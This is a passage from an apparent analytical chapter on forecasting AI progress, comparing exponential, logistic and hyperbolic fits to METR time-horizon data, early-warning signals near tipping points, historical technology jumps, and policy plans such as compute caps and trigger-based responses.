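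They chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. If a curve is 20% too low for every model, it misses GPT-4's horizon (5.4 minutes on the old tasks) by about 1 minute and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's (173 minutes) by about 35. After squaring, the newer model's error counts about 1,000 times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the years in which horizons grew from seconds to minutes have little effect on it.

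Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from about half to twice the estimate, and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is only slightly wider in proportion. A ten-minute error would be very large relative to GPT-4's horizon but negligible relative to the newer model's.

A logistic reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which the fitted curve places on 6 June 2025. o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore pass close to 100 minutes at the inflection point, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

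METR had already measured a longer horizon by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 minutes on the new ones, although the confidence interval for the second figure started at 170 minutes. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling soon afterwards, with a confidence interval that started at 5.3 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, eight times the ceiling.

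Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which is harder to refute. It multiplies an AI model's base capability by a boost from reasoning, the training that teaches the AI to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. When one factor slows down, the other can keep the product growing for a while, but continued growth after that requires another breakthrough.

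A product of equally steep, evenly spaced S-curves provably grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off. With two curves, the growth rate would halve once the first had levelled off, but in METR's data it roughly doubled. The model can fit this only if the reasoning curve is much steeper than the base curve.

The product stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential gives a horizon of roughly six hours, and then falls below it. If base capability had levelled off by then, as Ge and colleagues argue, and reasoning was about halfway to its ceiling, the product could at most double, to around 12 hours. METR's 27 hours is more than twice that, though it comes from different tasks.

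Some new technology may have started a third S-curve, as a defender of the model could argue. But a model that gains another curve whenever a forecast fails can explain any history without predicting what comes next. Ge and colleagues accept that we can judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning only from knowledge of the field.

The paper's comparison of curves has a separate problem. The table shows what each curve was fitted to and its typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error reported in the paper.

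| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | Success or failure on each task | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | Success or failure on each task | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 54 minutes |

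The single S-curve comes first partly because its fit minimised the same error that the table uses to rank the curves. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, becomes a single exponential when its reasoning part is switched off, so it could not have done worse than the single exponential if both had been fitted to the same target. Its error is three times as large, so the ranking reflects the fitting methods as well as the curves' shapes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Their later conference paper, *Position*, calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

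### Four shapes that fit equally well

A reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids this problem by fitting every shape to the same results in the same way. It estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, as the ECI's method does, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's method does not.

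It then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in horizons. All four curves fit the past data about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years. The table gives the average forecast, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
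|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Switching between a straight line and a quadratic moves the first date by ten months and the second by two and a half years. The S-curve almost never reaches either milestone. The reported ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human completion times as exact.

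The test on which the four shapes scored equally was also a fairly weak test of forecasting. It scored each shape on its predictions of individual results left out of the fit. When an analyst leaves out one task result for GPT-5, the fit still includes GPT-5's results on all the other tasks, so the shape of the curve hardly affects the prediction. A researcher at METR also objected that the data started too late, and expected some of the shapes to fit poorly if the analysis went back to GPT-2. With the older models added, the four shapes still scored about the same, but all of them fit a visible bend in the data poorly.

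The reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at some date. Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, which the data then narrow or shift. Here the data hardly changed the range for that date, so any date estimated by fitting such a curve to these data mostly reflects the prior.

The horizon at 80% success is also disputed. The reanalysis puts it at about a tenth of the 80% horizon for tasks of typical difficulty, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones can raise it. On the straight-line trend, this moves the forecast date for 80% success on one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason is that the reanalysis included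 tasks on which nobody had timed people, and the guessed times add noise that looks like variation in difficulty.

### Epoch AI's test on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves on models released after the data used to fit them. For METR's time horizons, it fits eight curves to models released up to January 2024 and records each curve's prediction error on models released in the following six months. It then adds the next model to the data and repeats the process. A curve with too many adjustable parameters has little advantage in this test, because fitting every fluctuation in the old data usually makes its predictions worse.

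The eight curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Because the second measure is a logarithm, a straight line fitted to it means that the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that the horizon grows double-exponentially.

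On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers' recent training may not have targeted these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

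More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, and the main conclusions held. It also removed single observations or blocks of them to see whether a different curve would perform best. On each measure, several other accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the two lines.

The winning model has a break in trend, after which reasoning models improve at a constant pace. Under a hyperbola, the pace would keep rising. The test supports acceleration over a single steady trend, but it is only weak evidence about the kind of acceleration.

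The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. In early 2024, forecasters had no data for the reasoning-model line because there were no reasoning models yet. The model is a good summary of what happened and a reasonable guide to the next few months, but it can't predict when another such break will come.

The three measures also do not give fully independent support, because they mostly cover programming and mathematics. In these fields, a program can check answers automatically and developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

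### A hyperbola that fitted for the wrong reason

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a post on LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted METR's horizons with the formula

H = c/(t* − t)^q

where H is the horizon, t* is the date at which it becomes infinite, and c and q are constants. The power q corresponds to a growth exponent r of 1 + 1/q. Even with q at 1, the mean squared error seemed to be a third of the exponential's. The fitted date depended heavily on q.

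| q | Growth exponent r | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

A commenter called gjm found the mistake. The post had fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizon, and the exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. It then compared the two by their errors in the horizon, which favoured the hyperbola. When gjm fitted both in the same way, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author checked this, agreed and corrected the post.

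The original results already hinted at the problem, because the fit kept improving as q rose, and the formula approaches an exponential as q becomes very large. The original analysis capped q at about 3, partly because similar powers in physics are usually close to 1. The first three dates in the table have passed, and horizons are still finite.

With an infinite horizon, AI could do any task of the kind METR tests, however long it would take a professional software engineer. The post also pointed out that this would not be a technological singularity, because such a system might still be unable to make a research breakthrough.

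### Rules for comparing forecasts

We can check several of these fits against METR's measurement from November 2026, which was not available when the fits were made. The table extends each of these fits to 20 November. The first row starts from a horizon of one hour in February 2025.

| Curve | Latest model in the data | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original exponential | February 2025 | 9 hours |
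| gjm's exponential | August 2025 | 24 hours |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | August 2025 | infinite since May |
| Single S-curve of Ge and colleagues | November 2025 | just over 3 hours |
| Measured by Kinniment and colleagues | – | up to 27 hours |

The measurement comes from new tasks, so a difference of a factor of two would mean little. The S-curve and the hyperbola are off by far more, and METR's original exponential is too low by a factor of three. The success of gjm's exponential is partly luck. The fit minimised errors in hours, which gave the newest models the most influence, and this helped because progress had recently sped up. If progress had slowed after August 2025, the same choice would have made the forecast too high.

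Forecasters should fit every curve to the same data, on the same scale, and minimise the same kind of error. For time horizons, a logarithmic scale is the better default because the measurement errors are proportional to the length of the horizon. If a conclusion changes when they fit the curves in hours instead, as it does for the S-curve, they should report both results.

Researchers should also judge curves by how well they predict the results of later models, as Epoch AI did. When there are too few later models for that, they should penalize extra parameters, for example with the Akaike criterion from the chapter on S-curves. The product of two S-curves has six parameters fitted to 15 time horizons, while METR's exponential has two parameters. A successful prediction supports a curve only as far ahead as it was tested, so a test at six months can't confirm a forecast for 2032.

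Finally, a forecast should state what result would prove it wrong. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low because of Opus 4.6. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original median, though on different tasks.

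Another post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. In its slowdown scenario, horizons return to doubling every seven months. METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests that the slowdown had not happened by November 2026, but it could still happen in 2027.

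Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 89 hours in November 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, those forecasts would overlap. By May 2028 they would be about 160 and 860 hours, far enough apart for a measurement to tell them apart, provided METR can find tasks that take people several months.

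## What can be seen in advance under each model

A curve that fits past progress well may still give little warning of what comes next. Under each model, the amount of warning depends on what can be measured before the change and how precisely.

### Growth rates on the three curves

Suppose A has reached 2 in the running example. It is then growing by 20% a year on the hyperbola, 10% on the exponential and 8.9% on the logistic. The hyperbola's rate is much higher than the other two, which differ by only 1.1 percentage points. If each reading of A has an error of 3.5%, a growth rate calculated from two readings a year apart is uncertain by about 5 points. Taking the readings five years apart reduces the uncertainty to about 1 point, which is still about as large as the difference between the exponential and the logistic.

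An exponential has no turning point, so the useful forecast is when A will reach a level that matters. Growing from 2 to 10 takes 16 years at 10% a year, 11 years at 15% and 32 years at 5%.

On a logistic curve, the warning is a falling growth rate, and two readings are enough to calculate the ceiling. If the rate is 10% at A = 1 and 8.9% at A = 2, it falls by 1.1 percentage points per unit of A and reaches zero at A = 10. An error of 1 percentage point in the second reading changes the calculated ceiling to 91 if the reading is too high, or to 5.7 if it is too low.

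On the hyperbola, the remaining time is one divided by the growth rate, or 5 years at 20%. If the measured rate is 20%, give or take 5 percentage points, the singularity is between 4 and 6.7 years away. The forecast becomes more precise as the date approaches. When A is 5, the growth rate is 50%, and the same 5-point error gives a range of 1.8 to 2.2 years.

These ranges assume that the forecaster already knows the growth exponent r is 2. Otherwise the forecaster must also estimate r by comparing growth rates at different levels of A. If the growth rate was exactly 10% at A = 1 and is measured as 15% at A = 2, the estimate of r is 1.58 and the singularity is 11.4 years away. If the measured rate is 25%, the estimate is 2.32 and the singularity is 3 years away.

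A rising growth rate may also not lead to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. In month 3, someone who assumed a hyperbola and calculated r from the latest growth rates would predict a singularity in month 6. In month 6, they would predict one in month 12. A predicted date that keeps receding is a sign that the hyperbola is the wrong curve, but it takes several rounds of forecasting to notice.

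Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we know the form of the growth equation. He suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether the feedback loop was getting shorter or had reached a minimum length.

Ship sizes once followed a trend towards a singularity that did not arrive. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the largest Royal Navy ships grew along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, launched about a decade earlier, was a commercial failure, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

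### Log-periodic forecasts

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues have tried to date singularities more precisely by using the fluctuations around a curve. Their formula, the log-periodic power law, is

p(t) = a + b(t* − t)^m × [1 + c·cos(ω·ln(t* − t) + φ)]

where p is the quantity measured and t* is the singular date. The first part is a hyperbola if m is negative. In fits to stock markets, m is usually between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite and only its slope becomes infinite. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t* approaches. With ω at 6.3, each peak of the cosine is 2.7 times as close to t* as the one before. If one peak came 100 years before t*, the next two would come 37 and 14 years before it, so a forecaster could in principle work out the date from the spacing.

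Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the formula to world population from the year 0 to 1998. A power law without waves put the singularity in 2078. With waves, the best fit gave 2056 and the second-best gave 2079. They then refitted the formula after adding or removing a few data points and got 2052, give or take 10 years. This estimate leaves out one of the eight versions of the data, which ended in 1970 and gave a clearly different result. The range measures how sensitive the fit is to a few points and doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

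A fit to the Dow Jones stock index since 1790 gave a similar date, 2053. But Johansen and Sornette rejected most of their fits to the index, using parameter limits that came partly from earlier work on crashes. Under their chosen fit, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, and would have had to nearly triple in the next five years to reach 100,000.

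Population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the predicted singularity. Johansen and Sornette argue that friction and limited size smooth out every real singularity, and they take the slowdown as a sign that the transition has begun. This makes the forecast hard to test, because both faster and slower growth would support it.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) examine the method as applied to stock market crashes in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*. They show that the singular date, t*, is one of the parameters that the data determine least well, because large changes in t* barely affect the fit if other parameters change with it. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from a true log-periodic curve, adding noise like that in Hong Kong's stock index before the 1987 crash. The average of the 1,000 estimates matched the right date from about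 60 trading days before the crash. But a real forecaster has only one series, and the standard error of a single estimate was about half the remaining time. If the estimated crash date is 60 days away, the 95% range runs from today to 120 days from now.

That is close to the best case, because the formula was correct by construction and the 1987 crash fits it unusually well. The record on real markets looks worse. Brée and colleagues examined a claim that all five bubbles identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 preceded well-known crashes. They counted every fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash and found twelve, but only two of the five bubbles matched one.

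Forecasts also change with the amount of data used. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, which defends the method, quotes a finding by the critic James Feigenbaum that, without the last year of data, the best fit to the 1987 crash predicted a crash in June 1986. The paper replies that the waves usually help to fix the date, but that a forecast so far ahead was not warranted in this case.

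Critics also objected to how the method's supporters counted successes. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* disclosed that a log-periodic analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds in 1995. Prices fell smoothly instead, and according to *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Johansen later argued that the fall was large enough to count. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* says that outsiders could not test the results because the details of the method were secret, and compares the patterns to the canals that astronomers once thought they saw on Mars. A forecast of an AI singularity by this method would have the same weaknesses and would rely on much less data than a stock index provides.

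### Slow recovery near a tipping point

A system's state can change little as it approaches a tipping point. In the fold model from the chapter on phase transitions, raising the outside push h from 0 to 0.38 moves the state x only from −1.00 to −0.63, but raising h slightly further makes x jump to the upper state. The clearer sign beforehand is critical slowing down, in which the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

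Suppose a small disturbance fades at rate κ and random shocks of size σ keep hitting the system. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) The variance of the fluctuations is then σ²/2κ, and the correlation between two readings taken Δt apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−κΔt). As κ falls towards zero, the system recovers more slowly, so the effects of successive shocks accumulate. The variance rises, and successive readings become more strongly correlated. The table applies these formulas to the fold.

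| h | State x | Recovery time (1/κ) | Variance, relative to h = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed such signals in a 2009 paper, which Dakos (2011) reproduces in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They explain that slowing down occurs in any continuous model approaching a fold, so an observer can look for it without knowing the mechanism in detail. It usually starts far from the threshold. They cite rising autocorrelation before eight past abrupt climate changes, and rising variance in brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure. They also warn that the moment of transition remains difficult to predict.

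*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory on yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, where their neighbours also benefit, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution (one part in 750 at a dilution factor of 750, for example). Populations could survive dilution factors up to about 1,600, but above that they always collapsed.

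The researchers held at least 46 populations at each dilution factor and tracked them for five days. Closer to the threshold, the fluctuations became more than four times as large relative to the average population, and they stayed correlated for more than a week, up from under two days. The fluctuations began to grow at a factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse. A one-day salt shock killed populations at high dilution factors, while those at low factors recovered.

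Slow recovery may also help to predict the state a system will jump to. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes an experiment that approached the yeast threshold from the opposite direction, lowering the dilution factor from 1,800 to 1,600. Recovery was slowest at a density of about 39,000 cells per microlitre. The researchers forecast that the population would jump to at least that density if dilution fell further.

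### False alarms and missed warnings

Dai and colleagues had dozens of copies of the same system, but most forecasters have only one. For a single system that follows the formulas above, measuring the variance to within about 20% requires a record about 50 recovery times long. In the fold model, that is 25 time units at h = 0 but more than 260 at h = 0.38. If conditions are changing, the system may tip before the record is long enough.

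Judging the signals by past transitions can make them look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations in constant conditions. None was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Shortly before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation. A chance collapse involves a rapid series of steps in one direction, which look like slow recovery.

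If researchers pick systems that are known to have collapsed, a rising signal doesn't prove that a tipping point was near. Treating it as proof is similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes a small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for a small chance that the accused is innocent. The eight climate records are open to this objection, but the yeast experiment isn't, because the researchers chose the conditions in advance and measured all the populations.

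When noise alone causes the jump, there is no gradual approach to detect. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large fluctuation can produce a pattern that looks like an early warning, whether or not a transition follows.

A warning can also be missed because conditions change too fast. In *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, van der Bolt and van Nes (2021) found in a model of cyanobacteria that a gradual change in conditions could make the population collapse, but only if it happened fast enough. To anticipate such a collapse, an observer would have to compare how fast conditions change with how fast the system adjusts.

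Slowing recovery can correctly signal that a threshold is near without showing what kind of change will follow. Scheffer and colleagues note that recovery can also slow near thresholds where the system changes smoothly and reversibly, so the slowing is not evidence that a change will be sudden or hard to undo.

The most serious problem with applying these methods to AI is that they require a system that fluctuates around a steady state, and a growing technology has none. If a setback leaves A 5% below its path when A is about 2, A stays 5% below on the exponential. On the hyperbola, the gap initially widens by 20% a year, and on the logistic it narrows by 2.2% a year. An exponential subject to random shocks would therefore drift further from any fixed trend over time, with rising variance and an autocorrelation close to 1, even if no tipping point existed.

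Slowing down could still be useful for studying the feedback loop in AI research. The effect of one extra improvement halves in one round if the reproduction number R is 0.5, in 7 rounds if R is 0.9 and in 69 if R is 0.99. With six-month rounds, the effect would take more than three years to halve at an R of 0.9, and it would be very hard to separate from everything else that changed in that time.

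Measuring the mechanism directly is often better, if anyone knows what it is. In the percolation example, counting the links would have given five years' warning of the giant cluster. Researchers studying the networks that suddenly learned modular arithmetic found the right measure only afterwards.

### How often technologies have jumped

If nobody can measure the mechanism, the history of other technologies gives a rough starting estimate of how likely an abrupt change is. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It counted a jump as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

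Fifteen of the trends had at least one large jump, and 12, or 32% of all the trends studied, had one that was also robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a jump in any given year.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Many of these features were not what the technology was mainly for. For example, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War sent shells 25 miles up, far above the previous record, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried a small payload.

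Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, had a jump of even ten years. This is weak evidence that AI progress will be smooth, because the survey measures jumps in years of past progress, and in a fast-moving field even a large jump equals only a few years. If time horizons double every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply them by about 145,000. A one-year jump would more than triple them, which most people would probably call abrupt, but it would be too small to count in the survey.

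Some of the jumps could have been predicted from the progress of a rival technology that did not yet hold the record. Aeroplanes improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic, so they had no effect on the record for crossing speed until their range became long enough in 1919. The first non-stop flight that year was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because an unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could therefore have predicted a jump in the speed record.

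A first jump can also be a sign of more to come. Grace found 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster progress a quick observation that needs checking. In 1986, physicists found a superconductor that worked at about 30 kelvin, roughly the limit that accepted theory allowed. It was made of a surprising material, and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin.

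### The observables compared

The lead times for the three growth curves start from A = 2 in the running example.

| Model | What an observer can measure | Lead time | Main way of being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A steady growth rate | 16 years until A reaches 10 | The rate changes later |
| Logistic | A growth rate that falls as A rises | About 12 years until the inflection point | Small errors in the rate greatly change the estimated ceiling |
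| Hyperbola | A growth rate that rises with A, and shrinking generation times | 5 years, but estimates run from 3 to 11 | Other accelerating curves look the same, or a limit takes over |
| Log-periodic power law | Waves that get shorter | Anywhere from none to twice the estimate | Many dates fit almost equally well |
| Feedback loop near R = 1 | How slowly the effect of one improvement fades | Depends on how fast R is rising | Other changes hide the effect, which can take years to fade |
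| Percolation | The number of links | Five years in the earlier example | Watching only the giant cluster |
| Fold, approached slowly | Slower recovery, with rising variance and autocorrelation | Unknown without the distance to the threshold and the speed of approach | Studying only systems that later collapsed |
| Jump caused by noise | The size of shocks compared with the distance to the unstable point | None for the date, only a probability | Mistaking a chance fluctuation for a warning |
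| Tipping caused by fast change | The speed of change compared with the speed of adjustment | Short if the change speeds up suddenly | Looking for a dangerous level |
| Jump caused by a rival technology | The rival's own trend, before it takes the lead | Often years | Tracking only the current record-holder |

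## When intervention works and how to plan across models

A warning helps only if people still have time to act on it. The same policy can provide decades of extra time under one growth curve and months under another, and a planner usually has to choose a policy before knowing which curve applies.

### The same slowdown on three curves

Suppose a policy permanently halves the speed at which A rises. Every later stretch of the curve then takes twice as long, so the policy adds as much time as was left. In the running hyperbola example, halving k when A is 2 adds five years, because five years are left, but halving it when A is 10 adds only the one year left then.

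The table gives the delay that this policy causes in the date when A reaches 8.

| Policy starts in | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 20.8 years | 32.3 years | 8.8 years |
| Year 5 | 15.8 years | 27.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Year 8 | 12.8 years | 24.3 years | 0.8 years |

Each year of waiting to intervene reduces the resulting delay by one year on all three curves. By year 8, the intervention has lost a quarter of its original benefit on the logistic and more than 90% on the hyperbola.

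Waiting does the least harm on the S-curve. If A were harmless until it passed 12, a logistic with a ceiling of 10 would need no policy. But harm may begin well below the ceiling. If it begins at A = 3, the logistic reaches that level in year 12 and the exponential in year 11, so the ceiling gives almost no extra time. The hyperbola reaches it before year 7.

Safeguards also take time to build. If one takes two years and must be ready before the hyperbola diverges, developers have to start by the time A reaches 5. If they need it by the time A reaches 8, they have to start when A is about 3.1 on the hyperbola, but could wait until 6.5 on the exponential and 7.6 on the logistic.

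Governments can lower k only indirectly, by restricting an input such as computing power. If research speed varies with the square root of computing power, halving that power cuts the speed to 71% and lengthens the remaining time by 41%. At A = 2 on the hyperbola, this adds about two years, compared with five from halving k. Doubling the remaining time would require cutting computing power by three quarters.

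Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cut of roughly that size. AI companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips and put at most 15% of their computing power toward making AI more capable. The company in their example starts at 64%, so by the square-root rule the cap would slightly more than double the remaining time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which fits the rule if about a year is left.

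The effect is different if software alone can't cause a singularity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes that assumption and finds that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving compute growth would lengthen a time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2 months, and there would be no singularity date to act before.

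A fixed cap on computing power may also become more restrictive over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computing power required doubled each year. If that continues, a cap that just allows such an innovation this year would allow only half the computing power a similar one needs next year. The cap would not affect innovations that need little computing power.

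### Margins and brief overshoots

Near a threshold, the aim is to keep a margin below the critical value. If researchers can measure the reproduction number R only to within 0.1, an estimate of 0.95 is not safe, because the true value could be above 1. In the fold model, a margin also protects against noise, because smaller shocks can tip the system as h nears its critical value.

Slowing a loop down is different from bringing it below its threshold. The two rival laboratories in the earlier example had a joint R of 1.1, of which 0.4 came from copying or building on each other's work. If both took twice as long to finish each round, R would still be 1.1 and the acceleration would still happen, but more slowly. If they halved what they learned from each other, R would fall to 0.9 and the acceleration would die out.

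Hysteresis determines whether reversing course after crossing a threshold helps. Going back just below the threshold stops a chain reaction, but a system that has passed a fold stays in its new state. AI research could be partly reversible. Bringing R back below 1 would end the acceleration, but the models and methods developed in the meantime would still exist.

A system can cross a tipping threshold and still recover if the overshoot is short compared with the time the system takes to tip. Ritchie and colleagues showed this in 2021 with simple models of climate tipping points, in which global warming peaks and then falls back to 1.5 °C. Slow systems, such as the Atlantic's overturning circulation, therefore tolerate longer overshoots.

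The fold behaves the same way. If h jumps from 0.3 to 0.425 and later returns to 0.3, x falls back to its lower state as long as the overshoot lasts less than about seven units of time. If h jumps to 0.525, the limit is under three units.

For a feedback loop, the number of rounds matters more than the number of months. If R stays at 1.1 for a year, a small extra gain grows by 21% with six-month rounds and about 140-fold with one-week rounds. An overshoot that does little harm while long training runs limit the speed of each round could do a great deal of harm once faster software loops replace them.

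### Three plans under three models

A planner who doesn't know which model is right can compare each plan's losses under every model. The losses here are invented, on a scale where an unprepared response to explosive growth has a loss of 100.

Acting now means slowing AI immediately, which loses 20 in benefits on any curve. Waiting loses nothing on the S-curve and 10 on the exponential, where a late response allows some harm. Preparing means a loss of 5 for monitoring, legal powers and safeguards, and leads to action only if a trigger fires. The trigger never fires on the S-curve. On the exponential, preparation allows a short slowdown that adds a further loss of 5. On the hyperbola, the trigger fires in time in 75% of cases, for a total loss of 25, and too late in the others, for a total loss of 105, so the average loss is 45.

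| Plan | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare, and act on a trigger | 5 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 80 |

Let p be the probability of hyperbolic growth, with the rest split evenly between the other two models. The expected cost is 20 for acting now, 7.5 + 37.5p for preparing and 5 + 95p for waiting. Waiting has the lowest expected cost if p is below about 4%, preparing does between 4% and 33%, and acting now does above 33%. A sceptic about self-improving AI, such as Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, might reasonably choose a different plan from someone who expects an explosion, even if they agreed on every cost.

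People who agree on p can also choose different plans if they estimate the losses differently. If an unprepared response to explosive growth caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, acting now would have the lowest expected loss whenever p was above 5%. If slowing AI caused a loss of 60 instead of 20, p would have to be above 78% for acting now to be the best plan.

Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss of the best plan under the same model. Acting now has a maximum regret of 20, which occurs on the S-curve, where waiting leads to no loss. The maximum regret is 25 for preparing and 80 for waiting, both on the hyperbola. A planner who wants to minimise the maximum regret therefore acts now.

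This rule is useful when nobody can estimate p, but it does not use p even when people know something about it. At p = 1%, the rule still leads to acting now, with a loss of 20, although waiting has an expected loss of only 6.

The case for preparing depends on how often the trigger works in hyperbolic cases. If it worked in more than 81% of them, preparing would have the smallest maximum regret. If it worked in fewer than 23%, preparing would never have the lowest expected cost. The planner should then wait when p is below 16% and act now when it is higher.

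### How early a trigger must fire

A trigger works only if its lead time, from when the condition is met until harm begins, is longer than the detection and response times combined. Suppose harm begins at A = 8 on the hyperbola in the running example, in year 8.75, and people need one year to confirm that growth has passed the trigger and two more to respond.

A trigger set at 20% annual growth leaves 3.75 years, so the response is ready with nine months to spare. A trigger set at 40% leaves only 1.25 years. Preparing in advance could shorten the response, but even a three-month response would leave no margin with the 40% trigger.

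A lower trigger leaves more time but causes more false alarms. If true growth is steady at 10% and each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points, about 2% of readings will be above 20% by chance, and 16% will be above 15%.

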